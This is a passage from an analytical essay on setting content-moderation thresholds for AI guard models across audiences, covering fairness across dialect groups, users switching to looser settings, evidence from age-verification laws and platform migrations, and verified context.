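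Using group membership to make a score more accurate may be easier to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a risk tool that considers sex because this improved accuracy, but the court did not rule on equal protection. Correcting a score based on the language of a message, without considering the writer's race, would be less like the rules that courts distrust.

A uniform threshold can also create legal risk. In areas such as employment and housing, American statutes prohibit policies that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended it. An employer could defend a filter by showing that it was necessary. Much of moderation falls outside those areas. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed requiring equal error rates for tools that assess defendants before trial, but the bill did not pass.

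Most services don't know their users' race or dialect, so they would have to infer it. Suppose 10% of messages are in a dialect, and a detector recognizes 80% of those but mislabels 5% of the others. A fifth of dialect messages would get the wrong cut-off, and 36% of the messages that got the dialect cut-off would not be in the dialect. In the earlier example, that cut-off was 27%, so the system would ignore those mainstream messages even if they had up to a 27% chance of being harmful. Adjusting each message's score according to the probability that it is in the dialect would avoid an abrupt switch between cut-offs. Inferring race or ethnicity also creates sensitive records, which European data protection law allows companies to process only under narrow exceptions.

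### Small groups

Comparing many groups makes unequal treatment look more common than it is. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per group, the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400, the difference was still 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results between groups many times to see how large a gap chance produces, and reporting that gap alongside the observed one.

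They calculate that detecting a 20% error rate in one group when the others have 10% takes about 200 cases per group. Detecting a 15% rate takes about 800. The deployer needs that many harmless cases per group to compare false-positive rates, and that many harmful cases to compare miss rates. If one message in 1,000 on a service is harmful, finding 200 harmful examples in a rare dialect could take years.

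A deployer with only a few dozen labeled messages from a group shouldn't set the group's threshold from those alone. It can start with the correction that works for all users and move toward the group's own estimate as more labels come in. In the meantime, sending doubtful messages from the group to reviewers who know its dialect would reduce wrongful blocks and supply the missing labels.

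## Whether differing local thresholds can be exploited

A service with a strict filter for children and a loose one for adults gives people a reason to pass for an adult. If some people can choose their setting or lie to get another, and they want what the strict setting blocks, the content they get would depend on the loosest setting they can reach, however strict the others are.

### Who would move

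Many of the people a strict setting protects do not choose a setting. In a survey for the Children's Commissioner's *Sex is kind of broken now* (2025), an official report from England, 59% of respondents said they had seen pornography online by accident, up from 38% two years earlier. More had seen it on the social network X (45%) than on dedicated pornography sites (35%). A child who comes across something while scrolling depends on that site's filter, and a looser setting elsewhere makes no difference. Some of these children may go looking later, and looser settings elsewhere would then matter.

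People in crisis mostly write in the app they already use, and a helpline notice there works the same whatever other services do. An exception is someone who asks about a method of suicide, gets a refusal and tries elsewhere. The argument that people can exploit differing thresholds fits best when someone wants help to harm other people, because that person has a definite aim and may have time to compare services and a reason to lie.

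Wanting what the filter blocks also doesn't indicate bad intent. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) discusses people who have to alter their inoffensive posts to get them past a filter that has censored them. Other people want the filter to work. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) extends the usual theory to users whose interests match the system's goals, such as a teenager who would rather not see gore.

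In the running example, STRICT blocks 4,995 harmless messages and 95 harmful ones in every 100,000. If everyone it blocks is equally likely to switch to LENIENT, about 98% of the messages that move there will be harmless. Even if people with harmful messages are ten times as likely to switch, only about one in six of those messages will be harmful. A service that treats switching as proof of bad intent will therefore mostly punish people whose messages were harmless.

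### When moving is worth the trouble

People will move only if the gain exceeds the trouble, and researchers have studied that choice as a game. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled a spam filter and a spammer. Only the spammer can alter messages, and each alteration involves some loss. The spammer chooses the change that gets the message through with the smallest loss, and makes it only if getting through is worth more than that loss. For example, a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. In tests, a filter that anticipated these changes could do far better than one trained in the standard way.

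Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, let honest people respond too. A "Jury" publishes a classifier $f$, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A "Contestant" with features $x$ then presents whichever features $x'$ maximize

$$f(x')-c(x,x')$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes only if that costs less than 2. In their example, a school might admit children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents could then fill an attic with books nobody reads.

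Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defense, because details about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. A company that doesn't announce which of its settings is loosest should still expect users to find out.

The same reasoning gives a rule for switching between settings. If an answer is worth $v$ to someone and switching costs $k$, they will switch when

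$$v\times(\text{increase in the chance of an answer})>k$$

Switching from STRICT to LENIENT before sending any messages raises the chance of an answer from 5% to 40% for a harmful request and from 95% to 99.9% for a harmless one. If people with harmful and harmless requests want answers equally, those with harmful requests gain seven times as much from the switch. After a block, people with harmless requests have more to gain, because LENIENT would let through 98% of the harmless messages that STRICT blocks but only 37% of the harmful ones, assuming that it flags nothing STRICT allows. Asking for proof of age right after a block therefore separates the two groups better than asking at sign-up, unless people with harmful requests want their answers much more.

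Making the rule stricter to stop gaming also burdens honest people. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), everyone who scores 50 or more is qualified, but people just below can push their scores up. If the rule-maker raises the threshold to 52 to keep them out, qualified people at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" of a classifier as the minimum effort or money each deserving person needs to be accepted, averaged across all deserving people. In moderation, an adult wrongly placed in teen mode has to provide a selfie or go through an ID check.

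*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) provides the closest model of switching between settings. In the model, users can't change their own data but can choose between services, as borrowers choose between online lenders. Each service learns only from the people who use it. If it retrains only on current users, it has no data on the kind of people who have left, so it can become more lenient and attract them back, and this cycle may never end. If services also keep past data, under certain conditions each one eventually classifies all its users correctly, and the people it should reject leave altogether.

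That result assumes a perfect classifier exists and that services learn the truth about everyone who uses them. Neither is true in moderation, but the warning about forgetting still applies. A children's service whose worst users have moved away will find little harm in its recent messages, and if it loosens its filter for that reason, they may return. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies a related effect, in which people decide whether to take part at all. The classifier then shapes the population it judges, so a measured base rate partly reflects the threshold already in place.

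### If a tenth of harmful requests move

Suppose that 10% of the harmful requests under STRICT move to LENIENT. The catch rate for the whole group falls from 95% to

$$0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 60\%=91.5\%$$

Misses rise from 5% to 8.5%, a 70% increase. The deployer won't see this in the error rates for each setting, because STRICT still catches 95% of the harmful messages it receives and LENIENT still catches 60%. To detect it, the deployer would have to track accounts that change setting soon after a block.

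Giving everyone STRICT prevents the loss, but it raises the false-positive rate for adults from 0.1% to 5%, which adds 49,000 false positives per million harmless adult messages. It also catches about 350 more of the harmful messages that adults themselves send. At the adult ratio of 20 false positives per missed harmful message, that offsets 7,000 of the added false positives. The other 42,000 are justified only if STRICT catches enough of the requests that have moved. If missing one of those requests is as bad as 500 false positives, the ratio used for minors, STRICT does better than LENIENT once about 240 have moved.

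MIDDLE is better than either over most of the range. The table compares all three settings for adults, using the same assumptions.

| Harmful requests that have moved, per million harmless adult messages | Best setting for adults |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 32 | LENIENT |
| 32 to 760 | MIDDLE |
| More than 760 | STRICT |

If 0.1% of minors' messages are harmful and a tenth of those move, 32 moved requests correspond to 320,000 messages from minors. Separate settings are therefore best as long as minors send less than about a third as many messages as adults, and STRICT for everyone is best only if minors send more than seven times as many. If every harmful request moved, these limits would drop to about 3% and 76% of the adult volume. Tightening the setting for everyone therefore makes sense only where there are many minors and switching is very easy, and even then MIDDLE is often enough.

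### What people did when rules differed

The most precise evidence on how users move between sites comes from pornography. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used individual browsing records to study US states with age verification laws, where prominent sites such as Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in the state. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 continued on the restricted sites through circumvention, 10 moved to unrestricted sites and 10 ended, so 40 continued in some form.

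Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not had risen by 48.1%. These are changes from different starting points, so they don't cancel out, and Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

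If harmful requests moved as readily as those browsing hours, the catch rate for the strict group would drop to 67%. That figure is probably too low for minors, because the blocked sites shut out adults too, and many of those who got around the restrictions were presumably adults looking for lawful material they were used to having.

Moving a whole community is harder. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, which moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted the first and banned the second. They estimate that daily posts fell by 55% and 73% between the 120 days before the move and the 120 days after. Fewer new people joined either community. Average posts per user rose, but mainly because the most active members were the ones who moved. Among people who kept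 the same username, activity fell.

Some evidence supports the worry that such a group becomes more extreme. On The_Donald's new site, the share of toxic posts among those about the group's favorite targets rose by 42%, though it didn't change significantly for Incels. But The_Donald also had 55% fewer posts, so the number of toxic posts about those targets would still have fallen by about a third, even if the same share of posts had mentioned them. Whether fewer but more toxic posts do less harm depends on who reads them and what the members do offline, which the study didn't measure.

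Both findings apply only roughly to chatbots. A new forum is of little use to someone whose friends stay on the old one, but a chatbot user can switch alone. Switching between two settings of one chatbot may also take less effort than getting past a blocked website. Chatbot users could therefore be more likely to move than Reddit users were.

People can also move toward stricter rules, so differences in strictness don't have to end with everyone on the loosest platform. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023), a theoretical study, models new platforms that compete with an established one through their moderation policies. A newcomer can take in people whom the larger platform has banned, or attract those who dislike what it allows. In the model, a platform can win this way even against one that is better at personalizing content.

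For some attackers, the loosest option is outside any company's service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely blames widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reports that downloadable models are approaching the leading American companies' models in hacking ability, which gives attackers more choice outside monitored services.

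This weakens the case for making every adult's filter stricter. If four fifths of the additional harmful requests it blocks succeed elsewhere (the same proportion as for the restricted browsing hours), the number of moved requests needed to justify MIDDLE for adults rises from 32 to 320 per million harmless adult messages. Blocking the remaining fifth is still a benefit, as is any loss of quality when an attacker has to use a weaker model.

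### A common minimum for grave harm

If every setting has the same threshold for a category of harm, nobody can get around it by moving to another setting. A uniform threshold suits grave harm to other people, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because the harm to the victims is just as bad whoever asked for the help. If a miss is again a million times as bad as a false positive and one message in a million is harmful, the weight $w$ is about 1, and STRICT is the best of the three settings for every audience, even if nobody moves.

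British law has a similar structure. The Online Safety Act requires services to manage the risk of illegal content for everyone, and also to protect children from other harmful material. Google's block on child sexual abuse material, which deployers can't switch off, is a minimum standard set by a vendor.

The category has to be narrow, because if the common filter wrongly flagged another 1% of all harmless messages, an adult on LENIENT would see about eleven times as many false positives as before. A minimum that covered violence in general would also bring back the problem with the genocide unit. The standard should be a probability of harm rather than a raw score. Even then, it covers only the services that adopt it.

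### Verified context

For less serious harms, the deployer can make it harder to get the looser setting by lying. Anyone can write "I'm a teacher" in a message. If people with harmful aims make that claim as often as others do, it doesn't help the deployer tell them apart.

Proof of enrolment, or the lack of it, can change the estimated chance of harm. Suppose that 80% of legitimate students can show through their university that they are on a course, but only 4% of people with harmful aims can. Proof then divides the odds of harm by 20, so a message with a 30% chance of being harmful drops to 2.1%, below the 4.8% threshold. But a lack of proof makes the odds 4.8 times as high, so a message with a 2% chance of harm rises to 8.9% and the system flags it. The fifth of honest students who have no proof therefore face more blocks than before. Verification programs leave out some of these students,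 such as school students under 18.

Guard models that take a written policy as input, such as the one introduced in *SingGuard* (2026), make it easier to separate the deployer's context from the user's claims. For example, the deployer can state in the policy that the service supports a pharmacology course, while anything users say about themselves stays in the content under review.

This works only if the model follows the policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models of this kind, calls testing them a largely unexplored problem. Some of its tests rewrite the rules under an unfamiliar policy framework, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. A deployer should run a similar test with its own policy, including harmless requests that the policy is meant to allow.

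### Account history and smaller gaps

A service can also combine signals from everything an account does, so that flags from one setting still count when the person moves to another. A flag at STRICT makes the odds of harm 19 times as high. If 0.1% of accounts have harmful aims and the errors are independent, an account with one flag has a 1.9% chance of being one of them. The chance rises to 27% with two flags and 87% with three.

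Repeated flags may share one innocent cause, as with AI-writing detectors, so three flags may be little stronger evidence than one. Repeating a blocked question is also weak evidence, since people with harmless questions often have more to gain by trying again. A pooled signal is therefore better for sending an account to a reviewer than for blocking it automatically. Pooling also reduces privacy, because what someone told a counseling service could affect how a homework tool treats them, and it doesn't stop someone from using a second account.

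Another remedy is to limit how far settings can diverge. If adults get MIDDLE instead of LENIENT, the difference in catch rate from STRICT shrinks from 35 points to 10. If a tenth of harmful requests still moved to the adult setting, the overall catch rate would be 94% instead of 91.5%. Fewer would move, because an answer would have to be worth 3.5 times as much to justify the same trouble. MIDDLE would produce 9,000 more false positives per million harmless adult messages than LENIENT, while STRICT would produce 49,000 more.

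The limit on how much thresholds can differ has to apply to measured catch rates, not to the cut-offs. A limit that makes sense between teenagers and adults on one chatbot could do damage if applied across unrelated services, since a history course and a counseling service have good reasons to differ widely.

### Treating like cases alike

Some people would object to different thresholds even if nobody exploited them, because the same sentence would be allowed in one place and blocked in another. The benchmark in *FlexGuard* is designed to allow this, since whether "unsafe" is the right label depends on the level of strictness.

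Whether different thresholds are inconsistent depends on which cases count as alike. If a nursing student and a 13-year-old ask the same question about overdoses, the likelihood of harm and the severity of a mistake differ. The cost rule applies the same principle to both people and can still give them different answers. It doesn't justify different answers when nothing relevant differs. If two schools teach the same course to children of the same age, and one blocks the reading list because its vendor's default is stricter, the students at that school have a fair complaint.

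The Children's Commissioner also complains that pornography sites show violent acts that publishers could not sell offline, although the harm to viewers is presumably similar. The report recommends auditing online pornography against the content standards used for offline publications.

A single setting for everyone wouldn't remove all unequal treatment either. Any threshold separates messages that are nearly alike. One set at 4.8%, for example, would allow a message with a 4.7% chance of harm and block one with a 4.9% chance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) examines how well threshold classifiers treat similar people similarly when people can change their features. Blocking borderline messages at random would make the cutoff less abrupt, but two people with identical messages could then get different results. It would also reward persistence, because if the system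 blocked such a message half the time, someone who sent it three times would have an 87.5% chance of getting it through at least once.

Consistency can still be valuable in itself. People can learn one rule, predict its effects and notice when a company breaks it. Some also think that everyone should live under the same rule even if separate rules would do less harm. In the running example, the harm added by a shared rule depends on how many audiences it covers. Using MIDDLE for both minors and adults raises the total harm from errors by 13% for minors and 44% for adults, compared with the best setting for each. Extending it to coursework makes the total there nearly six times as high. A company that values uniformity could reasonably accept one setting for minors and adults, but including coursework would mean blocking about 1,000 harmless messages in every 100,000 from students, instead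 of about 100.
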